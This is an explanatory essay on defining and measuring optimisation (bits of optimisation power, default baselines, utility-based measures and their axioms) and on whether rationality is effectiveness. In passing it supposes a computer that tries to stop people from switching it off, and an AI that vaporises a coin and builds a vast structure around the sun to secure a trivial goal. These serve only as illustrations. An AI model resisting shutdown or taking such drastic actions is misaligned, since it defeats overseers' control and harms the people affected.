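# What counts as optimisation, and is rationality effectiveness at reaching a goal?

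## The two questions and the concepts needed to answer them

In mathematics, optimisation is the task of finding the best member of a set, given a function that scores each member. For example, an exercise might ask for the number x that makes f(x) = 10x − x² as large as possible. The slope of f is 10 − 2x, which is zero at x = 5, so the answer is 5 and the maximum is 25. People also use the word for processes that change the world, rather than just find an answer. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Alex Altair, 2023) gives the example of a person who reads a manual, drives to a shop for an oddly shaped piece of metal and repairs a tractor with it. Some time later, a great deal of corn is growing in a nearby field. No one needs to have written down a function for this to happen, but random activity would almost never have left the field in that condition.

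Joar Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of "optimizer"*, uses two programs to distinguish the two senses. A linear-program solver finds the best values for a set of variables under linear constraints. If its output is connected to some environment, and the connection isn't cleverly arranged, there is no reason to expect the environment to move in any particular direction. A simple reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards and stores what it has learnt as a table of situations and actions, comes to push its environment steadily in one direction, although on Skalse's account it runs no optimisation algorithm inside. Skalse also compares a computer that solves linear programs very fast with one that solves them and tries to stop people from turning it off. The fast one may well be the better solver, so the difference between them is not one of strength. This is Skalse's reply to the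 objection that a solver, being a physical computer too, optimises at least its own hardware.

One question about optimisation that happens in the world is what makes something an optimisation process. Evolution, chess programs, people and gradient descent (a procedure that adjusts a model's numbers step by step to reduce its error) all produce outcomes that would almost never arise by chance, but they work by very different mechanisms. Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, writes on its page *Optimization* that researchers agree the concept is central but not on what it is, formally or even intuitively.

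The second question is whether being rational is simply being effective at reaching a goal. The philosopher Johanna Thoma describes instrumental rationality as taking the appropriate means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. The answer depends largely on what "appropriate" means. Suppose a woman who wants money pays $100 for a ticket with a one in a thousand chance of winning $5,000, and wins. The ticket was worth $5 on average, so buying it was a bad choice, even though she gained $4,900. If rationality is effectiveness, it matters whether effectiveness is judged by the result she got or by the results such choices tend to bring.

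### States, orderings and utilities

Three coins on a tray can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Each coin shows heads (H) or tails (T), so the tray has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states, which together form its state space. For the tractor and the field, the state space would contain every way of arranging the matter in them. A rule that fixes which state follows which makes the tray a dynamical system. Suppose the rule is to turn over the leftmost coin that shows tails every second, and to do nothing if there is none. Starting from TTT, the tray passes through HTT and HHT to HHH and stays there. That sequence is a trajectory, and because the rule is deterministic, each starting state has exactly one. Under a different rule, which turns over the leftmost coin every second whatever it shows, the tray alternates between TTT and HTT forever.

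Calling one of these trajectories an improvement requires a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better. Ranking by the number of heads puts HHH at the top, then the three states with two heads (tied with one another), then the three with one head, then TTT. The tail-turning rule moves the tray up this ordering until it reaches the top. An optimisation process, in the broadest sense, is any process that moves a system's state up some ordering of its states, whether or not it involves a mind. The word "preference" is slightly misleading because it suggests an agent with the ranking in its head, so Altair avoids it. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* gives the example of a ball rolling down a hill, where height supplies an ordering without anyone having a preference.

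The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states two conditions on such an ordering. Completeness requires that of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other, which allows ties. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Without transitivity, a system could move to a better option at every step and still end up where it began, so "up" would have no clear meaning.

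The same fault can cost a person money. Suppose she finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. She starts with A, swaps it for B, swaps B for C, and then pays a dollar to get A back. Each trade was acceptable to her, and she now has what she started with, less a dollar. Philosophers call this argument a money pump. Completeness is more doubtful as a demand on people, since it is not obvious that anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. Altair still requires it of his orderings, because if two states were incomparable, nobody could say whether going from one to the other counted as optimisation.

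An ordering of outcomes shows which of two is better, but not by how much. A utility function represents how much better by assigning each outcome a number. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can find Bangkok's utility by offering her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raising the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If this happens at 3/4, and we set Amsterdam's utility to 0 and Cardiff's to 1, then Bangkok's utility is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = 0.75.

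The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4, and the new scale describes the traveller's preferences as well as the old one did, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperatures. Cardiff's utility is 4/3 of Bangkok's on the old scale and 5/4 of it on the new one, so that ratio reflects the choice of scale and not her preferences. But the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff on both scales (0.75 against 0.25, and 3 against 1). Only ratios of differences stay the same when the scale changes, so only they are meaningful.

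Numbers that only rank outcomes are not enough for comparing gambles. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, which averages 3, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Relabelling the 5 as 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first gamble's.

None of this implies that the traveller has numbers in her head. Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, gives an example about ice cream. An agent that assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate will make the same choices among the entry's three gambles as an agent that assigns 8.1 to chocolate instead, and perhaps neither agent represents a utility function internally.

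Altair does not use utilities to rank outcomes that have already happened. In *Optimization*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) uses them for probabilistic outcomes, where an assessor asks how many of the possible plans have an expected utility as high as that of the plan under review. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of a plan's possible results, each weighted by its probability. People usually have to choose before they know the outcome, so answering the question about rationality requires utilities sooner than answering the question about optimisation does.

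### Probabilities, baselines and bits

A probability measure gives every set of states a size between 0 and 1, with 1 for the whole space. If the coins are fair and somebody shakes the tray, each of the eight states has probability 1/8. The set "two heads or more" contains four of these states, so its probability is 1/2.

Under the tail-turning rule, the tray reaches HHH with probability 1 from any starting point. That probability alone doesn't show what the rule achieved, so we need to compare it with how the tray would have ended up without the rule. The default distribution, or baseline, gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the optimisation process were absent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) interprets it as our beliefs about the outcome if we do not act, or if we take some default action.

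"Absent" can mean several things, and the numbers depend heavily on which is meant. If the alternative to the rule is shaking fair coins, the default probability of HHH is 1/8. If the coins are weighted to land heads nine times in ten, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. If the alternative is leaving a tray that starts at TTT untouched, the probability is 0. Altair's example is a planet under permanent fog. Space probes land all over it, roll a long way and gather in clusters. This would astonish anyone who expected each probe to stay roughly where it landed, but someone who knows that craters cover the surface would expect it. Altair accepts that there is therefore not always an objective way to measure optimisation. I think one has to accept this, because a measurement of optimisation is meaningful only relative to a stated baseline.

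Default probabilities are often tiny, so it is convenient to express them as a number of halvings, called bits. One eighth is ½ × ½ × ½, or three halvings, so it comes to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. One chance in a million is about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, while the weighted coins' 0.729 is less than half a bit. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. Two fair trays, shaken separately, both come up all heads with probability 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64, which is 3 + 3 = 6 bits. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky measures optimisation power by counting the halvings in the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved.

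### What a system does and how it does it

The idea of identifying a purpose from outward behaviour long predates these measures. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) sets out a version that covers both machines and animals. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The essay became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

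Rosenblueth and colleagues begin by distinguishing two ways of studying an object. A "behavioristic" study examines the object's inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and deliberately omits its internal organisation. A "functional" study, in their slightly odd usage, is mainly about that organisation. Taking the first approach, they call an act purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. By this definition, a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism behaves purposefully. A roulette wheel is designed not to, and a clock doesn't either, because it runs in good order but towards no final condition. A gun is also excluded, since someone may use it for a purpose but it can just as well be fired at random.

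They then reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, in which the remaining error corrects the movement while it is under way. A cat chasing a mouse qualifies, and it also predicts where the mouse is going to be and heads there. A snake's strike at a frog does not qualify, because it is over before any signal from the frog could alter it. Feedback does not guarantee success. A badly damped machine that follows a moving light can overshoot, overcorrect and swing wider each time until it misses altogether. They saw the same pattern in patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands swing more and more as they bring a glass of water to the mouth.

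This account had an advantage over older talk of purposes. They thought teleology had a bad name because people took it to require a cause that comes after its effect, whereas an error signal comes before the correction it produces. The weak point is the phrase "may be interpreted", which they conceded is vague. After criticism, Rosenblueth and Wiener returned to the topic in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950).

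Their opening distinction survives in current debates. A behavioural definition of optimisation depends only on what a system does or would do, while a structural definition requires a certain mechanism inside it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known structural definition. Under this working definition, an optimiser searches internally through a space of candidates for those that score high on an objective function, which the system must represent explicitly. Altair quotes this definition and sets it aside as too restrictive.

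The tray example shows how the two kinds of definition can classify the same machine differently. Suppose one machine follows the tail-turning rule, while another lists all eight states, counts the heads in each, picks the state with the highest count and sets the coins to match. Both leave the tray at HHH from any start, so they are equivalent if judged by where the tray ends up, but only the second is an optimiser on the structural definition. A
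 clockwork device that turns each coin over once and stops would also produce HHH from TTT, but it would produce TTT from HHH. A behavioural definition can exclude this device without anyone inspecting its mechanism, provided that the definition covers other starting points. Alex Flint's does, because it requires a system to reach a small target from many starting states despite disturbances.

Yudkowsky needed a behavioural notion because he wanted one term for both evolution and minds. He was already writing of a "Really Powerful Optimization Process" in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), and *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) treats intelligence and natural selection as special cases of hitting very small targets in a large search space. When a reader of *Optimization* asked how to separate a car-builder's power from that of the society around him, Yudkowsky answered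 that this was one reason he spoke of "optimization processes" rather than of an "optimizer". Building a nuclear power plant, for example, takes an economy and a history of science. His other reason was natural selection.

A term with that range has to be method-neutral, meaning that its definition does not fix in advance which ways of reaching a goal count or which is best. "The best chess player is the one who examines the most positions" is not neutral, since it favours brute-force search by definition. "The best player is the one who wins the most games" is closer to neutral. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that finding the highest of many hills seems a greater feat than climbing a single hill, even when the two summits are equally small targets. Yudkowsky replied that he was only adding up a measure over outcomes, not describing the space as a particular search method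 would encounter it. Designs that lie close together for a human engineer may lie far apart for a process that changes strands of DNA, so how hard a space is to search depends on the search method.

The same demand applies to definitions of rationality. If we define it as choosing whatever maximises expected utility, we build one rule of choice into the word's meaning. A definition based on getting good results leaves the rule open, but someone must then choose the problems on which the results count. That choice matters because different problems can favour different abilities, as when a chess tournament with one minute on the clock favours different players from one with two hours.

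## Hitting a small target in a large space

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power needs an ordering of outcomes, a default distribution over them, and the outcome that a process achieved. To apply it, find every outcome that ranks at least as high as the achieved one, including the achieved one itself and any that tie with it. Add up the default probabilities of all these outcomes and take minus the base-2 logarithm of the total. If x is the achieved outcome and P gives the default probabilities, then

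OP(x) = −log₂ P(outcome at least as good as x).

Suppose a system can end up in any of eight states, X0 to X7. The states are equally likely by default, and higher-numbered states are better. If a process brings about X4, four states are at least as good (X4, X5, X6 and X7). Their total probability is 4/8, so the process scores 1 bit. If it brings about X6, only X6 and X7 are at least as good, so the probability is 2/8 and the score is 2 bits. For X7, the probability is 1/8 and the score is 3 bits. X0 scores 0 bits, because every state is at least as good as X0. Scores need not be whole numbers. For X5, the probability is 3/8 and the score is about 1.4 bits.

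The sum has to include the better outcomes because the exact outcome's probability alone wouldn't distinguish success from failure. Each of the eight states has a probability of 1/8, so by that measure X0 would be as great an achievement as X7.

Real cases have far more outcomes. Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization* is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Nearly all arrangements of those atoms are not vehicles, and most of those that are would suit a driver less well than the Corolla. Rearranging the parts of the air conditioner, for instance, almost always leaves a car with a broken one. A few arrangements would be faster or safer, so the Corolla is optimised but not optimal. Nobody can calculate its exact score, and Yudkowsky concedes that the same holds for every domain that isn't small and formal. He treats the measure as an ideal for rougher methods to approximate.

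### What a bit is worth

Stuart Armstrong, in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), quotes a wiki definition under which a solution has 19.9 bits if finding one as good would take a million random tries. He asks what "a million random tries" means. One interpretation is to draw outcomes repeatedly from the default distribution. If each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of being at least as good as the solution, it takes a million draws on average to get such an outcome. A batch of exactly a million draws has about a 63% chance of containing at least one.

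A process that draws N outcomes at random and keeps the best also scores some bits. Suppose the outcomes form a continuum without ties. A tenth of all draws then fall in the top tenth of the ordering, a hundredth in the top hundredth, and so on. The default probability u of doing at least as well as a single random draw is therefore equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the average of −log₂ u is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. For the best of N draws, the average is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/ln 2, which is close to log₂ N + 0.83 for large N.

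| Random draws (N) | log₂ N | Average score of the best draw, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 4.23 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 10.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 20.76 |

A million random tries achieve about 20 bits of optimisation, and each further bit doubles the number of tries needed. At a million tries a second, 20 bits takes about a second, 40 bits takes nearly 13 days, and 60 bits takes about 36,500 years.

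A single random draw from a continuum averages 1.44 bits without any optimisation, and one from the eight-state example averages 1.09 bits, so a score of one or two bits from a single outcome is no sign that anything was optimising. Altair similarly notes in his *Draft* that the state in the middle of the ordering has one bit, although he feels that it ought to have none. He expects to care more about differences between states. On that measure, a system that goes from X4 to X6 gains one bit and a system that stays at X6 gains none.

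Repetition also raises the score, because bits from separate cases add up. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a machine that always solves an eight-state puzzle, for 3 bits. If somebody gives it the puzzle twice, the total is 6 bits, although the machine is no more capable than before. Averaging over the attempts fixes this, but an average over only a few attempts can mislead. A machine that nearly always reaches the best state might score 2, 2 and 3 bits on its first three puzzles, and the average of 7/3 would understate its ability. The reader proposed using the expected score over all the outcomes the machine tends to produce. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* likewise scores an action by its expected number of bits.

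### Predicting the end but not the steps

Yudkowsky illustrates the idea behind the measure in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) with a visitor whose friend drives her to the airport through a city she doesn't know. At each junction she has no idea whether he will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but she is confident that they will arrive at the airport. She would be just as confident if he lived in a different part of the city. She needs to know only that her friend wants her to catch the flight, plans well enough to get her there and knows the city. She can't work forwards from the present, as astronomers do when they predict the positions of the planets.

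Beliefs about skill work the same way. Yudkowsky is too weak a chess player to tell Garry Kasparov from a lesser grandmaster by their moves, and he would guess the same next move for both. When he calls Kasparov the better player, he is predicting that the game is more likely to end in a position where Kasparov has won.

The measure expresses this kind of success as a number. Suppose the drive has ten junctions with three choices at each, and only one sequence of turns reaches the airport in time. A driver who chose at random would succeed with probability (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. A driver who succeeds therefore scores 15.8 bits.

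*Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* (2012), a later discussion thread on the essay, contains an apparent counterexample. Anyone can predict that a long series of fair coin tosses will come up heads about half the time, even though nobody can predict a single toss, and the coin presumably isn't optimising. By this measure, the coin does almost no optimising. In 1,000 tosses the share of heads lies between 45% and 55% with a probability of about 0.9986, so even an ordering that puts all such results at the top gives only 0.002 bits. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* made the general point about physical systems that drift into disorder. Someone who is 99.9999% sure that the outcome will fall in a class containing 99.9999% of all states has no particular knowledge of the outcome.

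The formula does not include how unpredictable the steps are, though unpredictability makes the airport example striking. Readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether a program that plays provably correct checkers from the usual starting position optimises anything. Yudkowsky answered that it is the most powerful optimiser possible for that domain, and that it doesn't matter whether it is deterministic or provably correct.

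### Bits as evidence of an optimiser

The score measures how surprising an outcome would be if no optimisation process were present. Yudkowsky concludes that highly optimised outcomes are strong evidence for such processes. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this repeats a fallacy behind p-values, which measure how often chance alone would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. We should instead update our beliefs using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the actual outcome if an optimiser is present, divided by its probability if none is. Suppose we know that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 times.

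The objection is correct, and Yudkowsky's claim needs an assumption about what optimisers tend to achieve. The commenter's suggestion would work: assume that an optimiser is as likely to achieve any number of bits as any other. The likelihood ratio then doubles with every bit. But even a large ratio may not make an optimiser a more likely explanation than chance. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and an optimiser, if present, would hit the best one half the time. Seeing the best outcome gives a ratio of 1/2 divided by 1/1,024, which is 512. If the odds in favour of an optimiser were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, they are now 512 to 1,000, so chance is still more likely.

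All this assumes that the ordering is known. If it could be chosen after the outcome, someone could toss a coin 30 times, rank the resulting sequence at the top, and claim a score of 30 bits. Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that a hypothesis about what a mind wants and how powerful it is shorten the total description of events, with the hypothesis itself counted in that total. Specifying a random string of 30 tosses takes about 30 bits, so the hypothesis saves nothing unless the same goal also predicts further outcomes.

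### Large spaces, easy tasks and exhaustive search

A larger space of outcomes can raise the score even if the task is no harder. Suppose a machine has to print a whole number, the smaller the better, and it prints 0. If it can print numbers of up to ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible outputs, and 0 scores 33 bits if all of them are treated as equally likely. If it can print up to twenty digits, the same 0 scores 66 bits. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a similar case about finding a short program that reproduces the human genome. The search is probably equally hard whether it covers programs of up to one gigabyte or up to ten. But if all programs are equally likely by default, the larger space adds about 72 billion bits to the same program's score.

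This is a decisive objection to counting possible outputs, but the measure doesn't require us to count them. The default probabilities could come from observing what the printer does when nobody has programmed it. If each printer prints 0 one time in ten, whatever its maximum length, both score 3.3 bits. Adding outcomes that would practically never occur then doesn't change the score. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows the problem with giving every possible outcome equal weight. If we list a huge number of ways the laws of physics could break, and rank them all below the laws continuing to hold, anything that obeys the laws of physics looks like a superb optimiser.

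Even with a realistic default, the score doesn't track difficulty. Another reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks that each call for an output of 10 million bits. If all the bits have to be the same, only two outputs succeed, and success scores 9,999,999 bits. If the bits have to form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song, far more outputs succeed, so the score is lower. Yet producing a song takes much more work than producing identical bits, which needs only a few lines of code. Yudkowsky replied that the identical bits seem easy because we see the short program at once. They would be harder to find than a song for someone who tried outputs at random and learned only whether each one succeeded.

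Shane Legg gave the general reason for the mismatch in a comment on *Optimization*. A tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if a smooth slope leads to it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure. Another commenter suggested converting hard spaces into easy ones before comparing them. Legg replied that one could sort all the points by desirability and pick the first, but sorting them already solves the problem. I don't think the measure can avoid this objection if it is meant to reflect difficulty. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it reflects difficulty. He would define impressiveness separately, by combining optimisation power with facts about how the person judging searches for solutions.

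In the same discussion of *Optimization*, Tim Tyler objected that if we ignore time, resources and the number of candidates a method evaluates, the best method is usually exhaustive search, which tries everything. Armstrong answered this objection in the comments on *How to measure optimisation power*, arguing that the score depends on the outcome achieved and that an AI destroyed while still working through its list has achieved nothing.

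His opponent pointed out that the same search would then get different scores after ten minutes and after ten years. By the best-of-N calculation, a search that tests one candidate a second, in no useful order, reaches about 10 bits in ten minutes, after 600 candidates, and about 29 bits in ten years, after about 315 million. Armstrong accepted this because he was scoring a particular system, with its code, hardware and available power, rather than an algorithm in the abstract.

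That answers Tyler's objection, but it means a system can score high without being clever. As a reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* observed, a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account has more optimisation power than Einstein. Yudkowsky reserves the word "intelligence" for optimisation that uses resources efficiently and works across many domains.

### The world without the optimiser

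A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives a simple example of a default distribution. The owner of a room-tidying robot thinks that without the robot, the probability of the room being tidy would be 1/2,048. The robot tidies the room and scores 11 bits.

Even here, the owner has to decide what to leave out. A complete description of the tidy room with the robot includes the robot, so that exact state has zero probability in a world without it. To get 1/2,048, she has to group the tidy states with and without the robot together as "tidy". Physicists call this coarse-graining. It is easy when a robot tidies a room, but a powerful optimiser might change almost everything around it, and it would then be unclear which features of its world had counterparts in the world without it.

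The score for the drive to the airport depends on the alternative it is compared with, as it did for the tray of coins. If the alternative is leaving the car parked, the probability of arriving is zero and the score is infinite. If the alternative is a driver who turns at random at each of the ten junctions, the score is 15.8 bits. If the alternative is a taxi driver who succeeds 95% of the time, the score is 0.07 bits.

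The visitor can't predict the driver's turns, so random turns seem the natural baseline. She can't get that baseline from her actual beliefs, because she expects to arrive whichever way the car turns. She has to ignore the driver's competence while keeping what she knows about the car, the streets and the traffic, and she can do this only if she has already identified him as the agent. The measure can therefore test a suspected optimiser, but it can't find one in a world that nobody has yet divided into agents and surroundings.

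In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter suggested using a controlled experiment instead of imagination. The experimenter sets up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without it, and records what happens each time. This works well for robots and computer programs, and the experimenter settles the coarse-graining by deciding what to record. It helps much less with natural selection or a national economy, which nobody can remove while keeping everything else in place. Another commenter claimed that finding the right default is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and someone who could say how likely a taco is by default in each place would already know most of what she wanted to learn from the measure. For large, entangled processes, this seems to me the most damaging objection.

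In the same discussion, Garrett Baker objected to using anyone's expectations at all. The better we understand an agent, the less its results surprise us, so more knowledge would seem to make those results less optimised, and someone who knew everything would find no optimisers. Altair replied that the relevant surprise is what we would feel if we believed no optimiser was present. The robot's owner may know exactly how it works and fully expect a tidy room, but the surer she is that the room would have been a mess without the robot, the higher the score.

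Baker's objection therefore fails as first stated, but a version of it survives. Someone with complete knowledge of a deterministic world would know whether the room would have been tidy without the robot. A robot that leaves the room tidy then scores zero bits if it would have been tidy anyway, and infinitely many if it would not. Any score in between depends on somebody's ignorance of what would have happened without the robot, or on variation between the trials in her experiment.

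Baker also thought that a definition based on expectations was the wrong kind, like defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair answered that bits measure optimisation but don't define it, just as length measures how much of an object there is but "object" doesn't mean "a thing that has length". On his definition, moving up an ordering is enough to count as optimisation, and this requires no probabilities. Dovetail's terminology separates optimisation from its measurement, and it measures changes of state in bits only if the states have a probability measure.

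This avoids the problem with baselines but makes the concept of optimisation very broad. Altair's *Draft* contrasts the probes that roll into craters with a rocket that carries samples from the same planet back to Earth. Both move up an ordering, so both optimise. We again need a default distribution to say that the rocket hits a much smaller target.

### What an ordering leaves out

A score in bits also doesn't measure the stakes. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines a switch with two positions, one that saves the world and one that destroys it. If both are equally likely by default, forcing the switch into the right position scores 1 bit. (He uses the example to explain why optimisation doesn't violate the second law of thermodynamics. The operation has to release a bit of disorder somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat that nobody cares about.) A reader added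 the example of an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. It can score only about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a vast structure around the sun to power its efforts to make sure.

In *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong worried about the opposite case, in which an AI's solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter replied that this would happen because the problem leaves little room for improvement. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. This is a fair defence of bits as a measure of improbability, but it also implies that they are a poor guide to how much an optimiser will change things.

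Bits also have the same problem with gambles as rankings do, because they depend only on the order of the outcomes. Suppose a process in the eight-state example gives an even chance of X4 and X7. Its average score is 2 bits (the average of 1 and 3), the same as for getting X6 for certain. Now suppose that X0 to X6 have utilities of 0 to 6, but X7 has a utility of ten trillion. The gamble is far better than X6, but the scores are still equal because the order hasn't changed. If we then raise the utility of X6 to ten trillion minus one, X6 becomes far better than the gamble, and both still score 2 bits.

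A measure has to use utilities to compare gambles sensibly. If we instead treated every possible gamble over the eight states as a separate outcome, and spread the default probability evenly over all of them, getting X7 for certain would be a single point in a continuum. Its default probability would be zero, so it would score infinitely many bits.

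## Can the amount of optimisation be measured better?

When a process cannot fully control its outcome, Yudkowsky's measure averages the bits of the possible outcomes. This can rank a worse spread of outcomes above a better one. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel gave an example later in 2023, in a sequel to their *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, and each has a default probability of 1/3. One action guarantees the 3. Another gives an even chance of the 0 and the 4, so it has a higher average number of bits even though its expected utility is only 2.

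Two of the three outcomes are at least as good as the 3, so the sure thing scores −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits. The 4 scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the 0 scores 0, so the gamble averages 0.79 bits. The gamble scores higher because averaging bits treats them as utilities, and they don't match the actual utilities. Going from 0 to 3 is worth three times as much as going from 3 to 4, but it adds only 0.58 bits, while going from 3 to 4 adds 1 bit.

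Doing nothing, which leaves the default in place, also scores surprisingly well, averaging 0.72 bits with an expected utility of 2.33. The sure 3 therefore scores below doing nothing and the gamble scores above it, even though the sure 3 raises expected utility and the gamble lowers it. Subtracting 0.72 from every score would not change this order.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had already tried to build utilities into the formula. They replaced the default probability of outcomes at least as good as the achieved one with the share of default expected utility that those outcomes contribute, measuring utility upwards from the worst outcome. On this version, the outcome with utility 4 scores −log₂(4/7), or 0.81 bits. But if a fourth outcome is added with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of occurring, that score rises to 1.58 bits, even though an outcome that never happens shouldn't affect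 it. They feared that such an addition would push scores towards zero, but it actually pushes them towards the scores that Yudkowsky's formula gives.

One commenter proposed measuring optimisation by how often the default would yield a utility at least as high as the expected utility achieved. If utility is normally distributed by default and a process raises its expectation by one standard deviation, the default does as well about 16% of the time, which is 2.7 bits. This measure never ranks a worse gamble above a better one, but it can give them the same score. In the three-outcome example, the sure 3, the gamble and the untouched default all score 0.58 bits.

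### Six conditions and what they force

Let p be the default distribution, q and r distributions that some action might bring about, and U(q) the expected utility of q under a utility function u. The sequel sets out six conditions that a good measure, OP(p, q, u), should meet.

| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Continuity: small changes in p, q or u change the score only a little | OP is continuous in p, q and u |
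| Scaling: multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing | OP(p, q, αu) = OP(p, q, u) for α > 0 |
| Shifting: adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing | OP(p, q, u + β) = OP(p, q, u) |
| Zero: unchanged expected utility scores zero | If U(q) = U(p), then OP(p, q, u) = 0 |
| Monotonicity: higher expected utility scores higher | If U(q) > U(r), then OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u) |
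| Linearity: the score of a mixture is the mixture of the scores | OP(p, λq + (1 − λ)r, u) = λOP(p, q, u) + (1 − λ)OP(p, r, u) for 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 |

The scaling and shifting conditions exist because these changes leave the preferences unchanged. The linearity condition comes from an analogy with information theory, where the entropy of a source is the average information content of its messages. A seventh, informal condition is that the measure be interesting and not weird.

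Yudkowsky's measure satisfies scaling, shifting and linearity. It fails monotonicity and zero, as the example above shows, and it also fails continuity. If the utility of the middle outcome rises gradually from 3 to 4, the top outcome keeps its score of 1.58 bits until the two tie, when its score drops to 0.58. Altair's 2012 proposal fails shifting. In this setting, it divides the gain in expected utility by the size of the default expected utility, which gives the sure 3 a score of 0.29. Adding 10 to every utility reduces that score to 0.05.

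The six conditions together leave very little room, and the proof is short. By linearity, the score of any distribution is the average of the scores of its outcomes, so there is a function s that gives each outcome a score, and OP(p, q, u) is the expectation of s under q. That makes s a utility function in its own right. By monotonicity and continuity, s ranks all gambles exactly as u does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem on expected utility then applies: two utility functions that rank all gambles alike differ only in scale and starting point, so s = au + b for some positive a. The zero condition fixes b, because the default itself must score zero. What remains is

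OP(p, q, u) = a × (U(q) − U(p)).

The score is the gain in expected utility, in some unit. If the unit is the gap between the best and worst outcomes, the sure 3 scores (3 − 2.33)/4 = 0.17 and the gamble scores −0.08. These are sensible numbers, but anyone who had the expected utilities knew as much already. (Utility functions that rate every outcome the same have to be left out. Shrinking any u towards zero leaves its score unchanged by the scaling condition, yet at zero the score must be zero, so continuity would fail.)

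Measures that meet all six conditions exist, and the theorem gives their form, so "impossibility" is a slightly strong word for the result. The theorem also leaves open the factor a, which may depend on p and u in complicated ways. For example, dividing by the standard deviation of utility under the default would show how far a process had moved utility compared with how much it varies anyway. Any comparison between problems depends entirely on the choice of a, and the conditions provide no basis for making it. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel regard the theorem as moderately strong evidence that no choice will prove interesting. That seems fair as a guess about where to look, but it isn't part of the proof.

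The other option is to give up a condition. One commenter doubted both zero and monotonicity. Someone who wants money may earn more from a menial job than from robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it, and it is hard to see why the robbery should therefore count as less optimisation. The reply was that perhaps only useful optimisation deserves credit, however hard the feat. This is the earlier disagreement about difficulty, and the conditions favour desirability over difficulty.

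### Utility as description length

Expected utility can be written in bits. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021) starts from the idea behind Morse code, which gives the common letter "e" a single dot and the rare "q" four symbols. An ideal code for a probability distribution P uses −log₂ P(x) bits for an outcome x. Wentworth then chooses a distribution that makes the desired outcomes probable, regardless of how likely they actually are. In the code for that distribution, a finished house has a short description and a pile of lumber a long one, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

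Any utility function u on a finite set of outcomes yields such a distribution. Each outcome x gets the probability M(x) = 2^u(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes. The code length of x is then log₂ Z − u(x). Since log₂ Z is the same for every outcome, raising expected utility by one unit shortens the average description by one bit.

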